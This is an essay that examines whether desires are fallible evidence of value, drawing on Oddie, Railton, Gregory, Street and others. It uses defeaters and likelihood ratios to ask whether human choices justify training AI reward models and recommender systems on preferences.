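# Desires as Fallible Evidence of Value, and Whether They Justify Learning from Human Preferences

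## What it means for a desire to be evidence

Some philosophers hold that wanting something is fallible evidence that it is good. Here, a desire is a state of wanting something to be the case, and value is what is good or worth wanting, whether or not anyone wants it. Lauria and Deonna's collection *The Nature of Desire* (2017) includes two recent versions of the idea. Graham Oddie takes a desire to be an appearance of value, and Peter Railton argues that experience corrects desires much as it corrects beliefs. Engineers train many AI systems on human choices, as if those choices were evidence of what the systems should pursue. Whether the philosophical idea supports this practice depends largely on what "evidence" means and how much of it a desire provides.

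A woman is looking at her phone at eleven at night. She could go to sleep, but she wants to watch another hour of short videos, and she chooses to. What can someone watching her conclude about whether that hour is good for her?

If a woman spends her evening watching video clips, her choice is presumably some evidence that watching them is good for her, since she knows how tired she is and what sort of day she has had, and an observer doesn't. But the same choice could have several explanations. She may be resting after a hard week, or putting off thinking about tomorrow, or she may have meant to stop after ten minutes, but the next clip kept starting.

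### From value to a learned score

The company that runs the video feed is in the observer's position, but it watches millions of people and its chain of reasoning is longer. The hour has some value for the woman. If all goes well, that value shapes what she wants, and what she wants shapes what she picks. Software records her pick, and a learning program turns many such records into a score for each video. Anyone who reads the score as a measure of value is inferring back from the score to the data, then to choices, desires and finally value, and every link can fail.

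Desires can miss value because people are wrong about the facts. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, point out that even someone considering only their own interests can prefer the worse option because of a mistaken belief. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, gives the example of someone who badly wants a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has recently developed a severe allergy to cherries.

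Choices can be a poor guide to desires, or at least to the desires that matter. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, describes a smoker who knows she could quit, judges correctly that smoking is bad for her, and carries on out of weakness of will. If her desire is the craving, then her choice reflects it, but the desire is misleading evidence of what is good for her; if her desire is to be rid of cigarettes, then her choice doesn't reflect it. Hersch also imagines a mildly hungry person who gives a sandwich to a famished stranger. The choice isn't a mistake, but an observer who took it as a sign of what is good for the giver would be wrong.

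The later links are more mundane. A log may show that videos played for an hour but not that the viewer fell asleep after twenty minutes. Someone also has to assume a choice model, a rule that connects what people pick with how good it is. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that many papers on recommender systems assume that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one the user finds most rewarding. Anyone who builds a feed on that assumption has more or less decided that the hour of videos was what the woman found most rewarding.

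Preference learning covers methods that build the last part of this chain. For a chatbot, people compare two answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. Developers collect many of these choices and use them to fit a reward model, a function that scores answers, adjusting it until the preferred answers tend to score higher than the rejected ones. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. For a video feed, developers can use viewing time instead of asking people what they prefer. In both cases, training to raise the score also raises value only to the extent that the links in the chain hold.

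### Evidence that can fail

A chain with weak links may still carry evidence. Most beliefs about the world rest on evidence of this sort, which philosophers call defeasible. It supports a conclusion, but further information can outweigh or cancel it. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock gives the example of a wall that looks grey, which makes it reasonable to believe that the wall is grey. Someone who then learns that the wall is white and dimly lit should give up that belief, even though the wall looks as grey as before. In a deductive argument, nobody can reject the conclusion without also rejecting a premise, but here the premise that the wall looks grey remains true. Similarly, the woman still wants her hour after the observer has stopped believing that it will do her any good.

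Pollock calls information that forces such a retreat a defeater, and distinguishes two kinds. Suppose a man has seen only white swans and believes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, tells him that they are not. This is a rebutting defeater, separate evidence that the conclusion is false. Then Simon, whom the man trusts, tells him that Herbert is incompetent. This is an undercutting defeater, because it removes the man's reason to believe Herbert, who might still be right by accident. The man can also return to his old belief, since the only objection to it has gone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* gives a similar case from Roderick Chisholm, who worked on these questions before Pollock. A thing looks red to a viewer, who then learns that all the light in the place is red. The thing may still be red, but its looking red is no longer a reason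 to think so.

Both kinds of defeater can arise in the phone case. If the woman tells a friend that she felt worse after every such evening last month, the friend has a rebutting defeater, some reason to think that the hour is bad for her. If the friend learns instead that the app starts each new clip by itself and hides the clock, that is an undercutting defeater, which only weakens the friend's evidence that the hour is good for her. People often confuse the two. When they find out that clever marketing lies behind a craze for some pair of shoes, they conclude that the shoes are poor, though they have learned only that the craze is not a reliable sign of quality. Sometimes one fact is a defeater of both kinds. Heavy marketing, for example, might also be a reason to think that the shoes would not sell on their merits.

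### How strong the evidence is

Talk of defeaters leaves out quantity, and a learning system needs quantities. The usual measure of the strength of evidence compares how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true with how probable it would be if the hypothesis were false. For desires:

likelihood ratio = P(desire | good) / P(desire | not good)

The vertical bar means "given". Such a ratio is also known as a Bayes factor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that multiplying the odds one gave the hypothesis beforehand by this ratio yields the odds one should give it afterwards. A ratio above 1 supports the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 changes nothing.

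In a hypothetical case, an observer wants to know whether option A is better for someone than option B, and starts with a probability of 50% that it is. Suppose people want A over B in 70% of the cases where A is better and in 40% of the cases where it is not. On learning that this person wants A, the observer should multiply the initial even odds by 0.70 / 0.40, which gives odds of 1.75 to 1, or a probability of 1.75 / 2.75, about 64%. The desire is real evidence that A is better, but an observer who always drew that conclusion from it would be wrong in more than a third of such cases.

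Now suppose that an advertisement planted the desire and made the person equally likely to want A whether or not A is better. The ratio is then 1, so undercutting the evidence returns the probability to its initial 50% but no lower. Undercutting can also be partial. If the advertisement raises the chance of wanting A to 80% when A is better and 70% when it isn't, the ratio is about 1.14 and the probability is about 53%.

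Rebutting evidence, by contrast, outweighs a desire but leaves it with some value as evidence. Suppose there is no advertisement, but a report from people who have tried both options comes out in a way that is four times as likely if A is not better as it is if A is better. The report's ratio is 0.25. If the desire and the report are independent (once it is fixed whether A is better, neither makes the other more or less likely), their ratios multiply. The result is 1.75 × 0.25, or about 0.44, and the probability that A is better falls to about 30%. The report alone would have put it at 20%, so the desire still counts in A's favor.

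A desire is evidence only to the extent that the two rates differ. If people want A in 95% of the cases where it is better and also in 95% of the cases where it is not, their wanting it carries no information. The starting odds matter as well, just as a doctor reading a test result has to consider how common the disease is. If only one in five options like A is better than its rival, the same desire with the same ratio of 1.75 raises the probability from 20% to about 30%, so A is still probably the worse choice.

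Independence matters most when there are many people. Suppose A is better for everybody or for nobody, and ten people want it, each for their own reasons. Multiplying their ten likelihood ratios of 1.75 gives about 269, which raises the probability that A is better from 50% to over 99%. If the one advertisement gave all ten people the desire, the probability stays at 50%, and ten thousand more people who wanted A because of that advertisement would not change it. Many choices are strong evidence only if they don't share a cause that has nothing to do with value.

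To estimate figures like 70% and 40%, somebody must be able to tell when A really is better without relying on the desire. The same problem has come up in a debate in welfare economics. In *Preferences in Welfare Economics*, Hausman (2012) argues that getting what one prefers does not constitute well-being but can be evidence of it. As Hersch describes the account, a person's choices are evidence when the person has true beliefs about the options, is a competent judge of their own well-being, and chooses with it in mind. Checking those conditions requires some prior idea of what is good for people. Hausman thinks platitudes are enough, such as that enjoyment makes a life better and illness makes it worse.

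Hersch objects that the same platitudes support other measures, such as life-satisfaction surveys, equally well, and so give no guidance when surveys and choices disagree. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, adds that someone still has to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough. I think both objections show that calling preferences "evidence" does not establish the ratio's value, though neither shows that it is close to 1.

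### Three claims that sound alike

The claim that desires are evidence of value is easy to confuse with two other claims: that desiring something makes it valuable, and that other people should go along with a person's desires because those desires are the person's own.

The best-known statement of the evidential claim comes from Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1863). Mill argues that the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and likewise that the "sole evidence" that a thing is desirable is that people desire it. Critics have long answered that the parallel fails because "visible" means able to be seen, while "desirable" means worth desiring. This is a good objection to treating Mill's sentence as a proof, but it is much less effective against the weaker claim that desire is one fallible source of evidence among several. Mill himself gives a reason to discount some desires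 when he remarks a few pages later that the result of habit "affords no presumption of being intrinsically good".

The claim that desires make things valuable is different from the claim that they are evidence of value. It is usually a claim about welfare, and Heathwood calls this version the desire-fulfillment theory, which holds that what is good in itself for people is getting what they want. Heathwood traces how economists moved towards this theory. In the early twentieth century, A. C. Pigou thought that welfare consisted of states of mind and used people's desires to measure those states indirectly. Later economists came to treat the satisfaction of preferences as welfare itself.

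If desires are evidence of value, the allergy shows that the desire for the cherry pie was misleading. A desire theorist can reply, as Heathwood does, that the slice is still good in itself for the person who wants it, and bad on the whole only because being ill will frustrate so many of his other desires. On that view, anyone who gets something they want for its own sake gets some good from it, so there is hardly anything left for the desire to be evidence of. But if welfare is what people would want if they were fully informed, their actual desires are again fallible evidence, in this case of their informed desires. Oddie's thesis is neutral on whether value depends on desire.

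The remaining claim is that people's desires have authority even if they are not accurate evidence of value. Mill argues in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person with tolerable common sense and experience should lay out their life in their own way "because it is his own mode", whether or not that way is the best in itself. Hersch mentions a similar political argument, that an elected government ought to enact what people want regardless of whether it improves their well-being. Hausman is unpersuaded, and concludes in *Why Satisfy Preferences?* (2012) that there is little reason to satisfy preferences that are not good evidence of welfare.

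Suppose the company behind the video feed has reliable evidence that the woman regrets nearly every hour she spends on it late at night. If her choices count only as evidence of her welfare, the regret outweighs them, and the company should stop offering her videos late at night. If desires make things good for her, the company has to weigh her desire to keep watching against her desire the next morning to have slept. If her choice has authority because it is hers, the company may warn her or ask whether she would like a limit, but it must let her decide, even if she is likely to regret her choice.

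## Oddie: desires as appearances of value

In *Desire and the Good* (2017), a chapter of Lauria and Deonna's collection, Oddie argues that to desire something is for it to appear good in some way. To be averse to something is for it to appear bad, and to be indifferent to it is for it to appear neither good nor bad. Oddie calls this the value appearance thesis. On this view, desires are more closely connected to value than thermometer readings are to fevers. A high reading is evidence of a fever simply because the two go together.

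"Appear" here means what it means when a straight stick appears bent in water. Someone who knows about refraction doesn't believe the stick is bent, but it still looks bent. Similarly, the next cigarette can still appeal to a smoker who is sure it will do her no good. Oddie rejects the view, held by some philosophers, that nobody can want a thing without judging it to be good, because people want things they think are bad and things they have no opinion about.

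The thesis covers preferences as well. In Oddie's broad sense, to desire something is to prefer that it be so rather than not, and to prefer one thing to another is for the first to appear better. Some critics object that people stop desiring something once they believe it has come true, though it may still appear good to them. Oddie replies with the example of Héloïse, who longs for God to exist. A proof convinces her that God exists, and later an argument from the existence of evil convinces her that God does not. She moves from hope to satisfaction to frustration, but she prefers throughout that there be a God.

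Dennis Stampe wrote in 1987 that desire "is a kind of perception". He wanted to explain why wanting something seems to give a person a reason to pursue it, without further support from the intellect. Oddie also wants to explain how people know about value. In *Value, Reality, and Desire* (2005), Oddie argues that they learn about it through ordinary desires and need no special faculty of intuition.

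### Why a theory of value needs data

Oddie argues that a theory of value needs data, not just formal rules, to establish claims such as that pleasure is better than pain. One formal rule is that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. That rule would hold even if nothing were better than anything else, so it can't establish that pleasure is better than pain.

Oddie identifies the data using a general principle that when a thing seems to have a property, that is defeasible evidence that it does. If a rose looks pink, that is some reason to think it is pink. Likewise, if a walk in the hills seems good, that is some reason to think it would be good. Oddie doesn't have to invent these appearances for his theory, since things regularly seem good or bad to people.

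The data can't be beliefs. If a person's only reason for believing that pleasure is good is some other belief about value, we can ask for the reason behind that belief, and so on. Perception can stop this questioning because it isn't just more belief. For example, a woman who knows she is wearing rose-tinted glasses sees a white rose as pink but believes it is white.

Desires are likewise independent of beliefs about value. A drunk man may know that drink is distorting what appeals to him and still find it appealing. A theatergoer may believe a trusted critic who says a play is good, yet have no desire to see it. Since desires are also common, Oddie concludes that they are good candidates for data about value.

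The 2005 book also argues from how people talk about value. "It's good, but he has no desire for it" sounds ordinary, but "it's good, but I have no desire for it" sounds odd. Oddie thinks this is because people normally base their value judgments on their own experiences of value, which he takes to be desires, so a listener wonders what the judgment is based on when the speaker reports no desire. In a 2007 review of the book, also called *Value, Reality and Desire*, Timothy Chappell notes that the oddity vanishes when the speaker has some other basis, such as testimony.

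Oddie grants that the argument from data isn't decisive, because other states, including some emotions, also meet the conditions. The argument also leaves open the possibility that a theory of value needs data but has none. A nihilist, who thinks that nothing is good or bad, can accept that such a theory needs data and conclude that nobody knows anything about value.

The argument also doesn't show how strong the evidence is. If things that seem good are good more often than chance would predict, the likelihood ratio is above 1, but it could be 1.1 or 10. People can check the color of the rose by carrying it to a window or asking a friend, and they can also use instruments. For value, most of the checks are further appearances of value, such as what other people want or what the same person wants the next day. These checks can still help, just as a second look at a color can, but relying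 on them makes it harder to tell when a whole group of desires is wrong together.

### The pull of the good

Oddie's other argument starts from the way good things attract people. The original version, in the 2005 book, goes roughly as follows. When a person desires something, it seems to them to need pursuing. The good just is what needs to be pursued. So when a person desires something, it seems good to them.

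Oddie has since withdrawn this version. Something could appear to need pursuing without appearing good, even if the two properties always went together. Similarly, the morning star appears to be the brightest body in the morning sky, and Venus is the brightest body in both the morning and evening skies, but it doesn't follow that the morning star appears to be the brightest body in the evening sky. One could avoid this objection by defining "good" as "what needs to be pursued". But "needs" here amounts to "ought", and Oddie thinks that what people ought to favor can differ from what is good.

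The replacement is more modest. Oddie agrees with those who say a person can judge something to be good and be left cold, and even thinks this is fairly common. It would be much stranger if people who were directly aware of a thing's goodness were regularly indifferent to it or repelled by it. If being aware of goodness consists in having a desire, then whoever is aware of it is already drawn to it, and the connection needs no further explanation. This supports the thesis but doesn't bear on whether desires are reliable, because people are drawn to whatever appears good to them, and a swindler's offer can attract them as much as an honest one.

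Oddie's newer argument starts from the idea that each kind of value has an attitude that fits it. The admirable, for example, is what it is fitting to admire. Oddie proposes that an attitude fits its object when it represents the object accurately, not when people ought to have it. If a demon threatens to ruin the world unless people admire him, they ought to admire him if they can, but he is still not admirable. On Oddie's account, the attitude that fits goodness must represent things as good.

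That attitude can't require a belief that the good thing exists. Suppose a world contains happy egrets, but nobody in it ever favors anything. That world has some degree of value, so it must be possible to favor or disfavor it to the right degree. But if favoring it required believing that it is the actual world, anyone who favored it would have to believe that nobody favors anything. So the fitting response to goodness represents a thing as good without any belief that the thing exists, and desire does this. More complicated attitudes that include a desire might do it too, but Oddie argues that they would be rarer and would make the theory less simple.

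### Radioman and Radiowoman

Oddie, following Stampe, argues against the still simpler view that a desire is just a disposition to act. On that view, to want something is to tend to do whatever one believes will bring it about. His counterexample is Radioman, a character who originated with the philosopher Warren Quinn. A malevolent demon has planted a chip in Radioman's brain, and whenever he believes he can turn on a radio within reach, he does. He dislikes the noise, gets no enjoyment from turning radios on, and would be just as happy if there were no radios. He has tried to stop and can't.

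If desires were only dispositions, Radioman would want the radios on. He says he doesn't, and Oddie believes him. His disposition is more like a tic, or like the blushing of someone with social anxiety, and it gives him no reason to turn on a radio. It also isn't evidence that radios are better on than off, because nothing about their being on seems good to him.

Radiowoman turns on just as many radios. But to her a playing radio seems good, the prospect draws her, and when the sound comes on she feels satisfied. Given how things seem to her, what she does makes sense. On Oddie's view she also has some evidence that it is good for the radio to be on. (Someone who merely counted the radios would record the same thing for both of them. Whether an observer can share in Radiowoman's evidence is a further question.)

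Suppose the demon planted Radiowoman's desire too, and she finds out. Oddie compares her to someone looking at the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The lines still look unequal to people who know about the illusion, but their appearance no longer gives those people a reason to think they are unequal. Radiowoman's discovery is likewise an undercutting defeater. The demon would have made playing radios attractive to her whether or not they were good, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A playing radio may still be good, perhaps because there is a concert on, but she needs some other reason to think so.

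The demon matters because his choice had nothing to do with value. Every desire has a cause, and learning the cause doesn't always weaken the desire as evidence. A hiker is thirsty because her body lacks water, which is also why water is good for her, so learning the cause of her thirst should make her trust it more.

If Radiowoman never finds out about the demon, her desire is still defective, assuming that playing radios aren't good. She may be reasoning sensibly from bad data. Stampe required more than Oddie does here, holding that desires count as perceptions only if they are fairly reliable signs of goodness. By that standard, calling desires perceptions can't establish that they are reliable, because they must already be reliable to count as perceptions.

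### Disagreement and position

People want different things. If desires are perceptions of value, and value is the same for everyone, then it seems many people must be misperceiving it.

Oddie's answer is that people always perceive things from a particular position. To a woman in her garden, the shed looks bigger than the church tower across the valley, while to the priest at the foot of the tower, the tower looks far bigger. Both see correctly, and something would be wrong if they had the same view. Oddie thinks that desires also depend on where a person stands in relation to what they want. In a passage that Chappell quotes from the 2005 book, he says that a realist can therefore believe in impartial value "without condemning as defective or perverse" the partiality of people's desires.

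Suppose two mothers each want the last place at a good school for their own child, and it would be equally good for either child to have it. Their desires conflict, but on this account neither mother has to be mistaken, because each sees a real good from close up. An observer who took each desire as a sign that it would be better for that mother's child to have the place would learn nothing about which child should get it. The observer could still reasonably conclude that a place at the school is worth having.

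Judging a thing's size from how big it looks requires knowing how far away it is. A three-meter shed at twenty meters looks as tall as a thirty-meter tower at two hundred. Likewise, judging a thing's value from how strongly people desire it requires allowing for how close they are to it. A surveyor can measure distance without relying on how large things look, but there is no comparable way to measure how close a person is to some good, although family ties and shared history are clues. Without an independent measure, one could excuse almost any desire by appealing to how near or far the person is from the good, and the more desires one excuses this way, the weaker desires become as evidence of value.

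Adding more people doesn't help if they all see the matter from the same position. For example, if everyone in a village wants the bypass to run through the next village, their number is no sign that the route is better.

### Realists, idealists and nihilists

The value appearance thesis is about what desires are. Oddie stresses that it leaves open what value is, so realists, idealists and nihilists can all accept it. Realists think that things are good or bad independently of what anyone wants. Idealists, in Oddie's sense, think that facts about value reduce to facts about desires. Nihilists think that all the appearances of value are illusions. These views differ greatly on what the "evidence" amounts to.

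For a realist about value, a desire is evidence of something outside itself, much as the way a wall looks is evidence about the wall. In the 2005 book, Oddie defends a strong form of realism, on which facts about value can't be reduced to other kinds of facts but still have effects, including on people. If this is right, it explains why people would want good things more often than bad ones, since a thing's goodness helps cause people to want it.

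The simplest kind of idealist holds that whatever a person wants is good because the person wants it, which makes desires infallible evidence of value. On this view, the demon wouldn't have deceived Radiowoman, because making her want the radio on would have made it good for the radio to be on. Idealists who find this hard to accept can say that value depends on the desires people would have after reflection. Present desires are then fallible evidence again, as they are on the informed-desire view of welfare.

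A nihilist thinks the evidence is always misleading. Someone who is certain that nothing is good gives zero probability to any particular thing being good, and multiplying zero odds by a likelihood ratio still gives zero. Someone who only suspects that nothing is good could change their mind after finding how many things seem good. But that would be reasonable only if things were less likely to seem good in a world without value, and a nihilist who can explain people's desires by their biology and upbringing will deny that.

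### Wanting what seems bad

If desiring something means that it appears good to you, nobody can want a thing that doesn't appear good to them in any way. Two literary villains seem to be counterexamples. Satan, in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, says "Evil, be thou my good", and apparently wants things because they are bad. Iago, in *Othello*, sees goodness in another man and hates him for it.

Oddie discusses Satan's line in the 2005 book but misattributes it to Iago, as Chappell points out. Oddie replies that Satan can want what he believes to be evil, but can't want what he experiences as evil unless he is in conflict with himself, both drawn to and repelled by the same thing.

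Chappell finds this awkward and suggests the weaker claim that to desire something is typically, but not always, to experience it as good. This is less satisfying as a definition of desire, but it supports the evidential claim nearly as well, because evidence only needs to be right more often than it would be by chance. A few malicious or envious desires lower the likelihood ratio without bringing it to 1. Such desires weaken the evidence more for other people than for the person who has them, since Iago presumably knows that he is acting out of envy and his victims don't.

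Another difficulty is that babies want milk but presumably have no concept of goodness, so it is hard to see how milk could appear good to them. Oddie replies that when his cat, Cloudy, stares at an empty bowl, the bowl appears empty to the cat whether or not he has a concept of emptiness. People likewise see more shades of color than they have concepts for, and perhaps learn the concepts from the experiences. On Oddie's account, a baby's hunger could be an early experience of value, which the baby has without yet having the concept of goodness.

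Emotions raise a different problem, since they may be appearances of value too. Fear seems to present a thing as dangerous, and admiration seems to present a person as admirable. Oddie prefers desires partly because they are more common and partly because some emotions, such as delight, require believing that the thing has happened. An athlete who thinks he has won the gold medal is delighted. If he then learns that he misheard the announcement, he can still want to have won, but he can no longer be delighted about winning.

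Those are reasons to think that desire is the basic response to goodness, but they don't justify ignoring emotions, and Oddie doesn't claim that all appearances of value are desires. A man might badly want to send a cutting reply to a colleague and feel ashamed as he types it. If desires and emotions are both appearances of value, he has evidence for and against sending it, and a friend who knew only about the desire would miss the evidence against.

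### Gregory: desires as beliefs

The philosopher Alex Gregory thinks that desires are beliefs, not appearances. In *Might Desires Be Beliefs about Normative Reasons for Action?* (2017), he argues that wanting to do something is just believing that one has a reason to do it, meaning a consideration that counts in favor of it. The belief needn't be that one has most reason to do it, all things considered.

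Gregory's main evidence is that desires respond to information. The trailer for *Conan the Barbarian* looked thrilling to him, but he didn't much want to see the film because friends and reviewers had told him it was terrible. The trailer for *The King's Speech* looked excruciatingly dull, but he wanted to see the film enough to make sacrifices for it because he had heard it was fantastic. In both cases his desire followed his beliefs and went against the appearances. The Müller-Lyer lines, by contrast, still look unequal after someone tells us they are equal.

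Gregory (2018), in *Why do Desires Rationalize Actions?*, adds that desires can be irrational, unlike appearances. Suppose someone prefers taking the train to a conference over flying there, flying over staying at home, and staying at home over taking the train. These preferences are circular, and something seems wrong with the person's thinking. But if line A looked longer than line B, B longer than C, and C longer than A, the viewer would be experiencing a strange illusion and wouldn't be irrational.

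McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, replies that Gregory overstates how responsive desires are to evidence. A woman may know that a third coffee before noon will make her feel sick and still want it. People expect this of desires, but it is unusual for someone to keep a belief despite clear evidence against it.

On McCormack's own account, evidence affects desires indirectly. Whether a person wants something depends on how they picture it, and that picture is made up of their beliefs, perceptions and imaginings. For example, a woman who wants a coffee may lose the desire when she remembers that she has just brushed her teeth and imagines the coffee mixed with mint. Her desire has responded to information without anyone arguing her out of it.

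Perception can change in the same way. McCormack imagines Giulia in a forest of eucalyptus trees of a single species, where the saplings have round leaves and the mature trees have long ones. Giulia sees two kinds of tree until a friend explains that the leaves change with age, and then she sees young and old trees of one kind. On this account, the stubborn coffee drinker has a strong habit of imagining the taste of coffee, and the habit keeps producing the desire whatever she believes. McCormack also suggests that pleasures very easily trigger people's capacity for picking out value, so desires for bodily pleasures give more false alarms than other desires. McCormack offers this as a plausible model and doesn't test it.

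McCormack's account seems to fit stubborn desires better, while Gregory's fits desires that people reason their way into, such as wanting to catch a particular train. On either account, a desire may add little to the information it is based on. If Gregory wants to see *The King's Speech* only because a reviewer praised it, his desire and the review are not two independent pieces of evidence that the film is good.

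Gregory also objects to the claim that desires are evidence of value. If someone asks why you think a film is good, "because I want to see it" isn't a proper answer. If desires are appearances of value, it should be, just as "because it looks red" is a good answer to why you think a wall is red. The objection is strong for things a person knows only from trailers and reviews, where the proper answer is whatever made them want to go. It is weaker for other desires. If someone asks a runner why she thinks a glass of water would be good, "because I'm dying for one" is a fair reply. How good a reason a desire gives by itself may therefore depend on how much experience it is based on, which is where Railton's account starts.

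In one respect, Gregory's view makes desires look more trustworthy than they are. He considers Amy, a heroin addict who craves the drug intensely but believes she has very little reason to take it. He suggests, among other things, that a state so unresponsive to reasons is a drive and not a desire. That would keep many of the worst cases from counting as desires, but it wouldn't help anyone who had to judge from the outside whether a person was acting on a desire or a drive.

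### Evolution and the demon

Radiowoman could compare her desire for playing radios with desires that the demon hadn't planted, but Sharon Street's argument about evolution would leave her with little to compare it with. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) starts from the premise that natural selection has enormously influenced what people value. Ancestors who wanted to survive, looked after their children and returned favors would have left more descendants than those who were drawn to danger or felt moved to attack their own children. Street counts desires among the attitudes that selection has shaped, along with approval, disapproval and considered judgments.

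On Street's account, people inherit basic tendencies to feel that one thing calls for another, rather than whole moral opinions. A chimpanzee, for example, may feel that being groomed calls for grooming in return. Language and reflection came later and built on these tendencies. She calls the evolutionary story speculative and says her argument depends on its being roughly right.

The argument targets realists, who believe that some things are good independently of all such attitudes. Street asks how natural selection is related to those facts about value. If there is no relation, trusting one's desires is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would get one there only by luck. If there is a relation, the realist must explain it, and Street thinks the only candidate is that our ancestors did better because they could detect what was really good.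 She argues that this is bad science, because wanting to feed one's children helps them survive whether or not feeding them is good in some further sense, so an ability to detect that further fact would have added nothing.

Street offers an undercutting defeater, in the earlier sense, for nearly all desires at once. If selection would have made people want the same things whatever was good, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. This threatens Oddie's strong realism, which requires that value itself affects what people want, and Street would ask how such sensitivity helped anyone's ancestors survive or reproduce. Idealists avoid the problem because they hold that value depends on the desires people have ended up with.

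Knut Olav Skarsaune offers realists a reply in *Darwin and Moral Realism*. He agrees that our ancestors gained nothing from detecting facts about value, but denies that natural selection could be related to those facts only through detection. Suppose that pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it and pain usually bad. Selection led people to take pleasure in nourishing food, sex, the welfare of their children and standing in their group, and they came to want and value these things because of the pleasure. If pleasure is good, these things tend to be good because they are pleasant, so the same mechanism that made people value them also made them good for people, without anyone having to detect facts about value. David Enoch gives a similar reply that assumes survival is good.

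Skarsaune could be accused of assuming a claim about value in order to defend claims about value. He tries to avoid this by considering both possibilities. If pleasure is usually good, selection has pushed people towards the truth. If it isn't, many or most of our beliefs about value are false, and a realist should be willing to say so. This makes realism consistent with evolution, but it helps less with deciding how far to trust a desire. That depends on whether pleasure is good, and most people's confidence that it is comes from the attitudes that Street has called into question.

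For anyone who accepts that pleasure is usually good, the reply supports some desires more than others. It supports desires for food, warmth, company and other things people enjoy as evidence of what is good for the person who has them. It doesn't cover the tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of one's own group, which Street also traces to selection. Skarsaune allows that selection may have misled people there, although he thinks such tendencies influence people's beliefs less. A desire to see a rival group humiliated may therefore be as strong as a desire for dinner but much poorer evidence that its object is good.

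## Railton: desires as corrected by experience

Evolution may explain much of what people start out wanting, but people also change what they want. They try things and lose interest, or are surprised to like them. In his chapter in Lauria and Deonna's collection, Railton argues that such changes can be a kind of learning, and that experience corrects desires much as it corrects beliefs. If he is right, people can have some reason to trust a desire that experience has corrected, whatever first caused it.

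Railton's example is a law graduate who gets her dream job at a leading firm in New York. She works extremely hard and makes partner well ahead of schedule. She now has what she had wanted for years, but she isn't satisfied. She says she has learned that "this isn't the life I want after all".

It is hard to say what the lawyer has learned. People can only learn what is true, and most philosophers hold that desires are neither true nor false. Nobody would call a thirsty man's desire for water false because he has none. On the usual view, a belief is supposed to fit the world, while the world is supposed to fit a desire. The lawyer's world does fit her desire, so by that standard nothing has gone wrong.

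Railton replies that beliefs come in degrees, and that a degree of confidence isn't true or false either. Suppose a traveler's watch keeps poor time in the tropics. His 70% confidence that it is twelve o'clock isn't true or false, even though the claim itself is. His confidence can still be too high, given how inaccurate the watch has been, and a few missed appointments will lower it. Railton thinks a desire can be too strong or too weak in a similar way.

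### How the correction works

On Railton's model, a desire begins with a favorable attitude towards something, such as being a partner. The attitude produces an expectation that the thing will be satisfying or beneficial, and a motive to bring it about. If the person gets the thing and finds it better than they expected, the attitude strengthens. If they find it worse, the attitude weakens, and so do the expectation and the motive. Aversions change in the same way. Someone who dreads parties but keeps enjoying them will dread them less, and may end up looking forward to them. This process doesn't require the person to judge what is good.

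Railton gives no formula, but a standard rule for learning from errors can illustrate the idea:

new strength = old strength + 0.2 × (experience − old strength)

Suppose the lawyer's desire to be a partner has a strength of 10, and each month of being one turns out to be worth 4. After the first month the difference is −6. A fifth of that is −1.2, so her desire falls to 8.8. Over the next four months it falls to 7.84, 7.07, 6.46 and 5.97. The steps shrink as the gap shrinks, and her desire approaches 4 without dropping below it. The 0.2 is arbitrary. A larger number would make her learn faster, but one unusually bad month would also affect her more.

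Suppose a colleague never much wanted to be a partner, and starts at 1. If her months are also worth 4, her desire rises to about 3 after five of them. The two women began 9 points apart and are now less than 3 apart, because each month removes a fifth of the difference between them. The longer they work as partners, the more their desires reflect what being a partner is like, and the less they reflect whatever first made the women want it or not want it.

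This matters for desires planted by someone else. Railton describes advertisements that show a watch next to attractive, confident people, so that viewers picture owning it in a flattering light. If such an advertisement raises a man's desire for the watch from 5 to 10, the extra 5 points have nothing to do with the watch. About 1.6 of them are left after five rounds of correction, but he may keep all 5 if he never gets the watch.

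A desire that has survived experience is therefore better evidence than an untested one. In the earlier hypothetical case, 70% of the people for whom option A was better wanted it, and so did 40% of the others. Suppose that after a year of living with A, the figures fall to 65% and 20%. The likelihood ratio then rises from 1.75 to 3.25, and the probability that A is better rises from about 64% to about 76%. The gain comes almost entirely from people who tried A, were disappointed and stopped wanting it.

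A desire's survival is little evidence of value if experience couldn't have weakened the desire. As Railton acknowledges, people often can't identify the source of their disappointment. The lawyer might blame her apartment or her marriage and go on wanting to be a partner. Her first year might also be unrepresentative. People can learn only from differences they can recognize, so someone who can't tell boredom from tiredness may draw the wrong lesson from both.

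### Lonnie and the milk

Railton described this sort of learning three decades earlier, in *Moral Realism* (1986). In his example, Lonnie is traveling abroad, feels miserable, and craves something familiar, a tall glass of milk. He can't tell from how he feels that he is dehydrated, or that milk, being hard to digest, would further upset his stomach and worsen the dehydration.

To determine what is good for Lonnie, Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who knows everything about Lonnie's body, mind and circumstances and makes no mistakes in reasoning about how to achieve his ends. Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want if he were about to step into Lonnie's place, and the answer is clear liquids. He doesn't ask what Lonnie-Plus wants in his own position, because their needs differ. Lonnie badly needs more information, for example, which Lonnie-Plus has no use for.

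Facts about Lonnie's condition, not Lonnie-Plus's opinion, make clear liquids good for Lonnie. Those facts also explain the opinion. Railton compares the opinion to a fully informed physicist's estimate of how likely a uranium sample is to decay at a certain rate. The physics explains the estimate, which has no effect on the uranium.

This is a modest sort of realism. Lonnie's welfare depends on what he is like, though not on what he believes or currently wants, and Railton says that value of this kind exists only because humans do. This view lets Railton answer one of Street's questions, how value could ever have affected what people want. Dehydration makes people feel ill and water makes them feel better, so what is good for Lonnie can change his desires even if he has no special ability to detect goodness.

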